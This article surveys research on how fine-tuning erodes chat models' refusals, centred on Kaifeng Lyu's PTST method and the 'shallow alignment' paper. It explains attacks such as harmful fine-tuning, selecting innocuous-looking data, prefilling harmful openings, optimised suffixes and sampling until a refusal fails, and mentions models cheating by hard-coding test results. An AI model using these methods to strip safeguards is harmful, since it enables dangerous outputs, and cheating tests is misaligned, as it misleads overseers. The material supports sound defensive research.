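# Kaifeng Lyu on why fine-tuning weakens the safety training of language models

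## 2023: harmless fine-tuning is found to weaken a chat model's refusals

Kaifeng Lyu is a machine learning theorist who studies, among other things, why the safety training of language models is easily weakened. He and his co-authors have argued that further training on harmless material can lead a chatbot to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, and that how much this happens depends on the format of the text placed around the user's message. They attribute much of the weakness to safety training that changes little more than the opening words of an answer. On his homepage, Lyu calls current safety alignment "very shallow".

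*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) prompted this line of research. Researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford released it in October 2023, and Lyu had no part in writing it. He is joint first author of *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2024), which proposed fine-tuning a model without a safety instruction and restoring the instruction when the model is used. He is also third author of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, June 2024), which is about safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens. According to Tsinghua University's profile page, *Kaifeng Lyu*, he took his PhD at Princeton in 2024 under Sanjeev Arora, then held a fellowship at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and is now an assistant professor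 at Tsinghua.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing. A base model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

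More training turns the base model into a chat model. A good chat model explains how to change the lock on a front door but refuses to explain how to break into someone's house. In an example from Qi, Panda and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released openly in 2023, answers the break-in request with "I cannot fulfill your request". Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It usually combines example answers for the model to imitate with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal.

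Fine-tuning comes after all this. A locksmiths' trade body, say, might take the finished chat model and train it a little further on its own questions and answers. Each training example holds a standing instruction *s*, a user's message *u* and the wanted answer *a*. The procedure looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that makes this sum as small as possible:

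Σ −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

The sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more probable, but it contains no term for the house-breaking request. If fine-tuning happens to change the weights in a way that weakens refusals, the weakening does not increase the sum, and nothing in the procedure corrects it.

The developer of a chat model wraps each user message in a prompt template, which consists of fixed text and markers. In Llama 2-Chat's case, these show where the message starts and ends. The template may also include a safety prompt, an instruction to answer safely; Meta's begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." To measure safety, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the share that get a harmful answer. They call this share the attack success rate (ASR), even when nobody has attacked the model. Each study uses its own requests and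 its own judge, so ASRs from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

### The experiments of October 2023

By 2023, it was not very surprising that people could deliberately remove a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues confirmed this with harmful fine-tuning, after which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the most harmful grade of answer to 80.0% of test requests and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8%. More surprisingly, they found that customers with no bad intentions could also weaken a model's refusals through harmless fine-tuning.

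To imitate such customers, the team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching a language model to discuss images. They made one pass through each dataset. For Llama they followed Meta's official recipe, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers choose only the number of passes.

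The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each of the model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, using the policy, the instruction and a marking scheme. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers scoring 5, so it is an ASR with a fairly strict threshold.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate, before → after | Mean score, before → after |
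|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | 1.05 → 1.95 |

When Llama was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmful answers rose from one in 330 to about 53 in 330. The model still refused most of the requests it should have, and harmful fine-tuning did much more damage. But safety weakened in all five comparisons, and a company that tested the model only before customising it would have had no warning.

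After fine-tuning on any of the datasets, both models also complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The team guessed that either the original safety training covered those categories thinly or the pre-training text was unbalanced, but did not choose between the two explanations. When they fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommends, harmfulness generally rose further. Extra passes through the data did not reliably increase it.

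For each dataset, the team used the same standing instruction during fine-tuning and in the safety tests before and after it, so a change of wording could not explain the change in behaviour. This left open what would happen if the fine-tuning and test templates differed, a question Lyu and his co-authors took up four months later.

### Forgetting, the first suspect

Qi and colleagues proposed two explanations but tested neither directly. The first is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca consists of requests followed by compliant answers, so training on it may make a model more compliant in general. The second is catastrophic forgetting, which neural network researchers knew about long before chatbots. A network stores old and new skills in the same weights. When it trains only on a new task, updates that damage an older skill go uncorrected because the training data contains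 no examples of that skill. On this account, the locksmiths' model loses its refusals because its fine-tuning data contains none.

Lyu and colleagues took up the idea in the introduction to their own paper, calling it plausible that careless fine-tuning makes a model forget when to put safety ahead of helpfulness. This fits the findings that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage, since they make updates larger and noisier, which should overwrite more.

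If fine-tuning weakens refusals because the model forgets its safety training, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data should help. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data. The harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% without these examples to 21.8% with 250 of them and 19.7% with 500, but was 22.1% with 1,000. All of these rates were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to the original alignment's use of reinforcement learning, which a few hundred written examples cannot reproduce. They may be right, but the same result would also be expected if forgetting were only part of the cause.

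The paper's other proposed remedies also have gaps. A provider can screen customers' training data for harmful content, but Alpaca contains almost none. Testing each model again after fine-tuning would catch the accidental cases, but the team showed that a determined attacker can hide harmful behaviour from such a test. They also suggested strengthening the weaker categories during the original alignment and writing safety checks into the licences of open models.

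The fine-tuned models still handled ordinary tasks about as well as before, and did slightly better on a few. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened refusals much more than general competence, and forgetting alone does not explain why refusals would be lost first.

### Few weights, and a failed attempt to protect them

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Princeton looked for the reason inside the model. Their 2024 paper, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, whose acknowledgements thank Lyu for feedback, examines how much of Llama-2-7B-Chat its safety behaviour depends on. For each weight, they estimated how much the model's fit would change if that weight became zero, both on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. When the team set these to zero,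 the model complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. When they instead removed the top-scoring safety weights without excluding the ones that ordinary work also needs, accuracy fell to about 0.35 and the model was close to useless. Using a second method, which broke each weight matrix into independent components ("ranks"), they estimated the safety-specific part at about 2.5%.

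A behaviour that depends on such a small share of the weights might be easy to lose by accident, which would explain why forgetting affects safety in particular. But an experiment in the same paper counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply overwrites the safety weights, since freezing those weights should then prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues froze growing shares of them and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca examples. With 10 examples, freezing the largest share they tried, about 67%, lowered the ASR from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the ASR fell only from 94% to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new paths through the network that bypass the original safety mechanism without removing it. The team had few other strongly aligned open models to try and tested only the Llama-2 chat family, so the 3% figure may not hold for models trained differently.

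### Lists and sums

If fine-tuning merely wore refusals away, one harmless dataset should be about as bad as another of the same size. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, also from Princeton, showed that this is far from true. Their method compares the direction in which a harmless example *z* pushes the weights with the direction in which a known harmful example *z′* pushes them. For a single small training step at learning rate η, the harmful example's loss falls by roughly

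η ⟨∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*z′*)⟩

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the list of slopes that says how the loss responds to each weight. If the product is large and positive, learning the harmless example also teaches some of the harmful one. They calculated it over only the first ten tokens of each answer, having found that those carried the clearest signal. A second and cheaper method compared the model's internal representations of the two examples.

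Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 13.0%, as judged by GPT-3.5. The 100 examples ranked highest by the method that needs less computation raised it to 71.0%, slightly above the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. The chosen examples looked innocent. Many were requests for lists, and others were sums or unit conversions. When the team picked examples of these kinds at random from Alpaca, the ASR was 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for maths questions. When they rewrote the answers in the original random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front, the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

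That last experiment is hard to explain by what the data teach alone, because the questions were the same and the answers had changed mainly in format. He and colleagues conjecture that a model trained to open with "1." becomes less likely to open with "I'm sorry". They also tried school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The 100 examples closest to harmful data produced an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 furthest away, although both sets improved the model's maths by similar small amounts. In principle, a customer could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by choosing examples carefully.

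Ranking Alpaca examples only by gradient similarity to harmful examples failed, with the bottom 100 doing slightly more damage than the top 100. The ranking worked only after the team also subtracted each example's similarity to safe refusals. On GSM8K, the method that needed less compute got the order backwards. The effect of the selected data carried over to other models but was weaker. On Gemma-7B-Instruct, Google's open model, the figure was 49.3% for the selected data and 34.2% for random data.

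Wei et al. reported an ASR of 94% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples without freezing any weights. He et al. got 18.7% with the same model, 100 random Alpaca examples and a similar test that looks for refusal phrases. Differences in training settings and in how each team filtered the data may explain the gap, but its size is a reason to trust comparisons within a paper much more than any single percentage.

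### The other side of the comparison

These studies all varied what came after safety training, whereas *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025; published in the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 proceedings) varied the safety training itself. Meta does not release its alignment data, so the team built a substitute. They took the Llama-2-7B base model, taught it to follow instructions, and added to its training up to 7,700 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's safe answers. Some versions learned from the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, others from the least similar or from a random sample.

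They hypothesized that safety training on material resembling the later task produces a narrow guardrail, which that task then easily disrupts. The results suggest that similarity matters somewhat, though not in every setting. Among models trained on 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca left 44.67% of test answers harmful in the high-similarity version and 39.67% in the low-similarity one. The largest difference the paper highlights is 10.33 percentage points. But with 1,000 examples, the random draw did worse than either, at 56.33%, and in one of the tests with openly harmful data, the low-similarity version did slightly worse.

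It is unclear how this fits with the Princeton result. He and colleagues found the damaging examples by looking for data unlike safe refusals, whereas Hsiung and colleagues report more damage when fine-tuning data resemble the safety set. The two findings may be compatible because the papers measure similarity differently, one by comparing gradients and the other by comparing internal representations. Each safety example also pairs a harmful question with a safe answer, so data could resemble the safety set without resembling its refusals.

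Hsiung and colleagues' figures show more plainly that the quantity of safety data matters. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the version trained on all 7,700 safety examples gave harmful answers to 32.33% of requests, fewer than any version trained on 5,000. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 55.33%. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on 1,000 examples gave harmful answers to about 21% of requests, against 63% for the model with no safety training. After fine-tuning on one harmless dataset, the 1,000-example versions ranged from 45.33% to 56.33%.

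## February 2024: fine-tuning without a safety prompt and restoring it in use

Lyu and colleagues asked whether deliberately using different templates for fine-tuning and testing could keep a customised model safe while preserving most of the skill it had just learned. They called the resulting method Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). It leaves out the safety prompt during fine-tuning and includes one when the model is used.

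### The owner, the attacker and the template

The paper is about a well-meaning owner, such as the locksmiths' trade body, who fine-tunes a chat model, puts it online and wraps every message in a fixed template. Someone who wants harmful answers can type any message but can't change the template or see the weights. The owner also has some way to measure whether the fine-tuning was worthwhile.

That last condition ruled out Alpaca. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on it, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 82.92% to about 26%. They therefore chose data that improve the model, mainly school math problems from GSM8K.

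Lyu and colleagues compared five templates. Two of them, a bare "Question" and "Answer" layout and the layout that came with Alpaca, omit the markers that format a prompt as a conversation for Llama. The other three include them: a plain chat template, the Alpaca layout inside chat markers (which Qi and colleagues had used), and the plain chat template with Meta's safety prompt in front.

Developers normally used the same template for fine-tuning and for use, and the official fine-tuning code for these models usually did too. Neural networks tend to do best on inputs that resemble their training data, so changing the template's wording between training and use risks losing some of what the model has learned. Lyu and colleagues saw that this loss could also help the model's owner, because any unwanted readiness to comply that the model picks up from harmless examples should be strongest in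 the format used to train it.

The team first measured harm with AdvBench, a common set of 520 blunt harmful requests. Some fine-tuned models did well on it but still answered other requests they should have refused, so the team built a harder set, DirectHarm4. It has 400 requests, 100 each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation, the categories that fine-tuned models most readily complied with. The requests contain no tricks, and a well-aligned model should refuse them easily. As in the 2023 study, the attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers that GPT-4 graded as most harmful. One fine-tuned model had an ASR of only 0.26% on AdvBench but 11.00% on DirectHarm4. Given how the team picked the categories, DirectHarm4 figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

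### School mathematics

The main experiment made six passes through GSM8K with each template, repeated with three random seeds. These are the average results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | GSM8K accuracy | ASR on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.39% | 11.00% |
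| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain chat | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain chat | Safety prompt (PTST) | 30.00% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca in chat markers | Alpaca in chat markers | 33.08% | 46.42% |
| Alpaca in chat markers | Safety prompt (PTST) | 21.76% | 1.00% |

With the plain chat template at both stages, the model gets better at maths and its ASR quadruples, much as the 2023 findings would suggest. Using the safety prompt at both stages gives a stranger result. The prompt held the ASR at zero before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning with the prompt in every training example, the ASR with the prompt is 18.08%, higher than for the model fine-tuned and tested without it. Removing the prompt at test time lowers the ASR to 6.83%.

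PTST reduced the attack success rate from 18.08% to 1.08% and lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. The drop in attack success rate is far larger than the standard deviation across seeds, which was about 2.5 points for the first rate and 0.1 for the second.

Using different templates for fine-tuning and testing isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. When the team fine-tuned in the plain chat template and tested with the Alpaca layout in chat markers, the ASR was 20.50%, nearly double the figure for using plain chat throughout. The large, consistent gains came from adding a safety prompt that had been absent from fine-tuning. Safety prompts other than Meta's also worked. Self-Reminder, a template with safety instructions before and after the user's message, gave an ASR of 21.50% when the team used it at both stages and 0.17% when they added it only after plain-chat fine-tuning. For In-context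 Defence, which shows the model a sample refusal first, the figures were 27.58% and 0.42%.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Lyu and colleagues tracked accuracy and ASR over the six passes of fine-tuning. With one template throughout, the two generally rose together, so stopping early preserved some safety but sacrificed some maths accuracy. PTST, by contrast, kept the ASR low for the whole run.

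Switching to a different safety prompt after fine-tuning helps somewhat. A model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt and then given Self-Reminder had an ASR of 6.92%, well below 18.08% but well above the 0.17% for a model fine-tuned without any safety prompt. The damage seems to carry over, at least in part, from one safety prompt to another, rather than affecting only the exact prompt the model saw in training.

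On GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the safety prompt after plain fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered the ASR from 22.75% to 4.50%, with almost no loss of accuracy. That drop slightly overstates the benefit of PTST, because the original model already had an ASR of 27.25% without a safety prompt, and much of the improvement is the prompt's usual effect on this model. The results with the prompt present in use are more informative. The original model's ASR was 0.75%, compared with 4.50% under PTST and 27.00% when the prompt was also present in fine-tuning.

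Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, was much less safe to begin with. With the safety prompt in use, its ASR was 4.50% before fine-tuning, 48.00% after fine-tuning with the prompt, and 19.00% under PTST with the plain chat template. PTST avoided most of the increase in ASR, but the model still answered about one in five of these requests.

The team also fine-tuned Llama on 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of questions with worked reasoning. The ASR was 36.25% with the plain template throughout and 2.50% under PTST. With PTST, the model scored slightly higher on the easier of two science tests and slightly lower on the harder one. These results come from a single run, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes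 to the fine-tuning set-up, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact numbers. Fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, a set of patients' questions with doctors' replies, did little damage to safety, and no combination of chat templates pushed the ASR above 4%.

PTST did less well against optimised attacks. The team appended strings of characters that an existing attack method had tuned to break Llama's refusals. With plain chat throughout, 36.67% of these attacks succeeded. PTST reduced this to 15.00%, compared with 2.00% for the original model with its safety prompt.

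### Mixing in refusals

Qi and colleagues had already tried adding refusals to the fine-tuning data, with partial success. Lyu and colleagues used many more, mixing 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer, into GSM8K. This worked very well on DirectHarm4 even without PTST. The ASR fell from 11.00% to 0.25% with plain chat throughout, and it fell to 2.50% with the safety prompt throughout.

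However, most of the added requests were single sentences asking directly for something harmful, as were nearly all those in AdvBench and DirectHarm4. To test less familiar requests, the team wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 items that open like a school maths problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. In one, Billy works out how many packs of beer he needs for a party, then wants to invite his friends to a drunk-driving competition.

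| Template in fine-tuning → in use | ASR on GSM-Danger, GSM8K only | ASR with safety examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat → plain chat | 22% | 14% |
| Safety prompt → safety prompt | 38% | 12% |
| Plain chat → safety prompt (PTST) | 5% | 4% |
| Alpaca in chat markers → safety prompt (PTST) | 1% | 1% |

The original model's ASR was 4% with plain chat and 0% with the safety prompt, so training on thousands of refusals did not fully protect the fine-tuned model from requests that resembled its fine-tuning data. PTST came close to full protection without using any refusals. GSM-Danger is a narrow test, though, because all its items make essentially the same final request and imitate the one dataset the model had just trained on. The results with added safety examples also come from a single run.

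### What it costs, and who can switch it off

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the pair of templates. Switching from the Alpaca layout in chat markers to the safety prompt lowered accuracy by more than eleven points to 21.76%, hardly better than the original model's accuracy with either of those chat layouts and no safety prompt. An owner who adopts PTST has to test the accuracy of the chosen pair, since the safety figures alone (1.08% and 1.00%) don't show the difference.

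The protection is also in the template rather than the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can remove it, but an attacker who can only send messages through the owner's website can't. Owners may also drop the safety prompt, as Meta did in August 2023 when it removed the prompt from the default settings in its Llama 2 code, accepting some loss of safety to make the model more helpful. The GSM8K results may help explain that choice, since adding the prompt cut accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52% before any fine-tuning.

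Lyu and colleagues write that "our understanding of PTST remains quite limited". They suggest that the model can combine a skill learned under one template with a safety rule stated in another, but they leave open how. They also point out that the practice has precedents. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt, trained it partly on those answers without the prompt, and then put a safety prompt back for its evaluations.

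### Tests by other groups

In the same month, Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues published BackdoorAlign, which also relies on text that the provider adds when the model is in use. The provider mixes a few refusals into the customer's data and puts a secret string in front of each one. The model learns to link the string with refusing, and the provider then silently adds it to every user's message. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, gives the string's length as 150 tokens and the number of safety examples as 11. Unlike PTST, BackdoorAlign needs safety data, but in both methods the protective text never appears next to the customer's own examples, so the model can't learn from them to link that text with ordinary compliance.

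An independent comparison of the two comes from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*. They set a harder task than the one PTST was designed for, replacing between 5% and 25% of a customer's 1,000 examples with openly harmful ones. The rest were film reviews to sort by sentiment. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The figures are the share it flagged as unsafe, averaged over the five levels of contamination:

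| Defence | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.36% | 53.06% | 45.52% |
| PTST | 11.70% | 16.26% | 9.82% |
| BackdoorAlign | 15.16% | 6.04% | 42.14% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 22.84% | 31.58% | 30.26% |
| SafeGrad | 4.02% | 2.92% | 5.78% |

PTST was the best of the older methods on two of the three models and the only one to keep unsafe answers below 20% on all three, although it used none of the 100 safety examples that the others had. SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that works against a safety objective, did better but roughly quadrupled the computation. PTST weakened as the share of harmful data grew, with unsafe answers on Gemma rising from 3.70% at 5% harmful data to 19.70% at 25%. It also had the lowest average accuracy of any method across three tasks, at 77.95% compared with 80.34% for no defence.

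These numbers support half of the original claim. Yi and colleagues show that a safety prompt helps when it is first added after fine-tuning. But their comparison doesn't include a model that had the prompt both during fine-tuning and in use, so it can't show whether leaving the prompt out of training made the difference. Other papers are unlikely to settle the ranking either. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

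### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

In October 2025, two teams independently developed a related method, and both called it inoculation prompting. When the training data show an unwanted behavior, the developer adds an instruction asking for that behavior, trains the model as usual, and then removes the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting on four kinds of flawed training data. One was a set of programming exercises whose answers cheated by hard-coding the result for the single test shown. When the training prompts said that the code should work only on that test, the trained model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less. Inoculation worked better overall than PTST, which they used as a baseline. PTST made only a small difference in a task about restaurant reviews. In a task about flattery, the best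 of seven PTST wordings only slightly reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers.

This is a poor result for PTST as a general remedy, but it is weaker evidence about the use Lyu and colleagues had in mind. Two of the four main experiments used a base model, which had no earlier safety alignment for a prompt to restore. The training data also taught the fault directly, whereas maths problems contain no harmful requests. And Wichers and colleagues put the safety instruction in the user's message, while Lyu and colleagues put it in the separate slot for standing instructions. Both studies found that a mere difference between the training and test prompts was not enough. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, training with an irrelevant instruction, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse than training with an instruction that asked for the fault.

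Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that if an instruction already makes the wanted answer probable, fine-tuning has less left to change, so the model is less likely to adopt the behaviour everywhere. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals.

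The same reasoning could explain the odd 18.08% result, though neither team tested this. Meta's safety prompt made Llama much worse at answering maths problems, so fine-tuning with the prompt had more to change, and some of that change may have weakened the prompt's effect on the model. If so, using a safety prompt during fine-tuning has the opposite effect to inoculation.

Like PTST, inoculation depends on wording. Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in areas far removed from programming. Inoculation largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, but a later instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still trigger it, even though that sentence had not appeared in training and asks for nothing harmful beyond insecure code.

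### Masked or erased?

If a sentence in the template can bring refusals back, fine-tuning can't have removed whatever produces them. Yisen Wang of Peking University makes this claim about further training in general, saying in the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it."

The evidence comes from Li, Si and colleagues' *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), which Wang co-wrote. They studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and first tested prompts, including the two that Lyu and colleagues had borrowed. On an 8-billion-parameter model made by training Llama 3 on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, In-context Defence lowered the share of harmful answers from 29% to 1% on AdvBench and from 33% to 17% on another test.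 Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 77%, a larger drop than PTST caused with plain chat.

That trade-off made them suspect that reasoning and refusing compete inside the model. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of the signal reaching it, then removed the weights that scored in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. Harmful answers dropped sharply, while removing a random 20% of the network had no such effect. They then trained small add-on modules to make the full model's internal response to harmful prompts resemble the pruned model's. This restored much of the safety and largely preserved the reasoning.

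The pruning result fits the suspicion of Wei and colleagues that fine-tuning bypasses the original safety mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure deliberately protects the weights that matter most for safe answers and the random control does not. It is also unclear where the recovered caution comes from. Li and colleagues say the DeepSeek-derived models did not start from aligned ones, so some of it may come from pre-training or from DeepSeek's own answers. Masking alone also does not explain why Llama, after fine-tuning with its safety prompt, became less safe with the prompt than without it.

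## June 2024: safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens

If fine-tuning leaves most of what produces a refusal in place, it may instead damage what makes a refusal start. Qi and colleagues, with Lyu as third author, argued this in a June 2024 paper. They define shallow safety alignment as safety training that changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

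### How an answer begins

On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The team then tested base models by prefilling their answers with stock refusals. In prefilling, whoever controls the software writes the first words of an answer and the model continues from there. Without a prefilled refusal, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 16.4% when its answers had to begin with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help, so a base model has learned from ordinary text how to finish a refusal. Safety training can therefore make the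 model look safe just by getting it to start one.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. If *p* and *q* are two models' predictions for the next token, it is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. The team took a harmful answer to each instruction, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and compared the chat model's prediction with the base model's at each position along it. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

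Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.00095, and the model will look safe in a test that sends plain requests. But if the harmful first token is already in place, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.95. If the only alternative to that token is a refusal, the KL divergence is about 2.3 at the first position and zero at every later one.

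The real model showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of one were already written, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were. Qi and colleagues trace other known attacks to the same weakness. Some attackers append a string to the request, usually optimised to make the model begin with something like "Sure, here is". Others sample many answers under different settings until one does not open with a refusal.

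They think the model takes this shortcut because nothing in safety training rewards it for staying safe beyond the first few tokens. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a weapon and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what comes after one. Theorists developed related arguments into proofs in 2025 and 2026.

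### Why harmless answers disturb refusals

With the toy model's invented numbers, harmful fine-tuning also has its strongest effect on the first token. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a harmful training example has a loss of 6.9 on the first token and only 0.05 on the rest. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were likewise largest over the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, and to 87.9% after six.

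An appendix to the paper offers an explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data, which contain no harmful openings, can also weaken safety training. The team fine-tuned the same model on Samsum, a set of conversations with summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. The gradients were again much larger over the first few tokens. Llama's earlier training had made it very likely to start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets begin directly with the summary or the query. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates also affect refusals, which begin in the same positions.

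The timing of the damage is consistent with this account. Ten updates on Samsum raised the ASR from 1.5% to 22.1%, and the full run of more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%. On the database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end. The account would also explain why He and colleagues could do so much damage by putting "1." in front of harmless answers. It is compatible with the forgetting explanation and adds where the forgetting happens. But the timing shows only that the damage comes early in training, not that it comes through the opening tokens, and the authors call the idea a hypothesis.

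### Teaching a model to turn back

If safety training is shallow because no example shows a model recovering from a bad start, one remedy is to write examples that do. These safety recovery examples begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In the paper's illustration, an answer to a request for bomb-making instructions gets a few words into its first step and breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request". Neither human writers nor the model would produce such text unprompted, partly because it makes little sense.

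The team built these from 256 triplets, each with a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. Half the time, training used the request and the refusal alone. The other half, it inserted the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with *k* drawn evenly from 1 to 100. The model learned to produce only the refusal, not the harmful opening. To protect its ordinary abilities, the team mixed in everyday Alpaca requests *x′* with the original model's own answers *y′*, and minimised the average of

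0.2 × [−log p(*r* | *x*, first *k* tokens of *h*)] + 0.8 × [−log p(*y′* | *x′*)]

Without Meta's alignment data, the team had to apply this to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat rather than build it into the original safety training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
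| Optimised string (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores on five other tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding barely changed. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. That alone wouldn't show that the model is safer, because KL divergence measures the size of a difference and not whether it is an improvement, so the attack results matter more.

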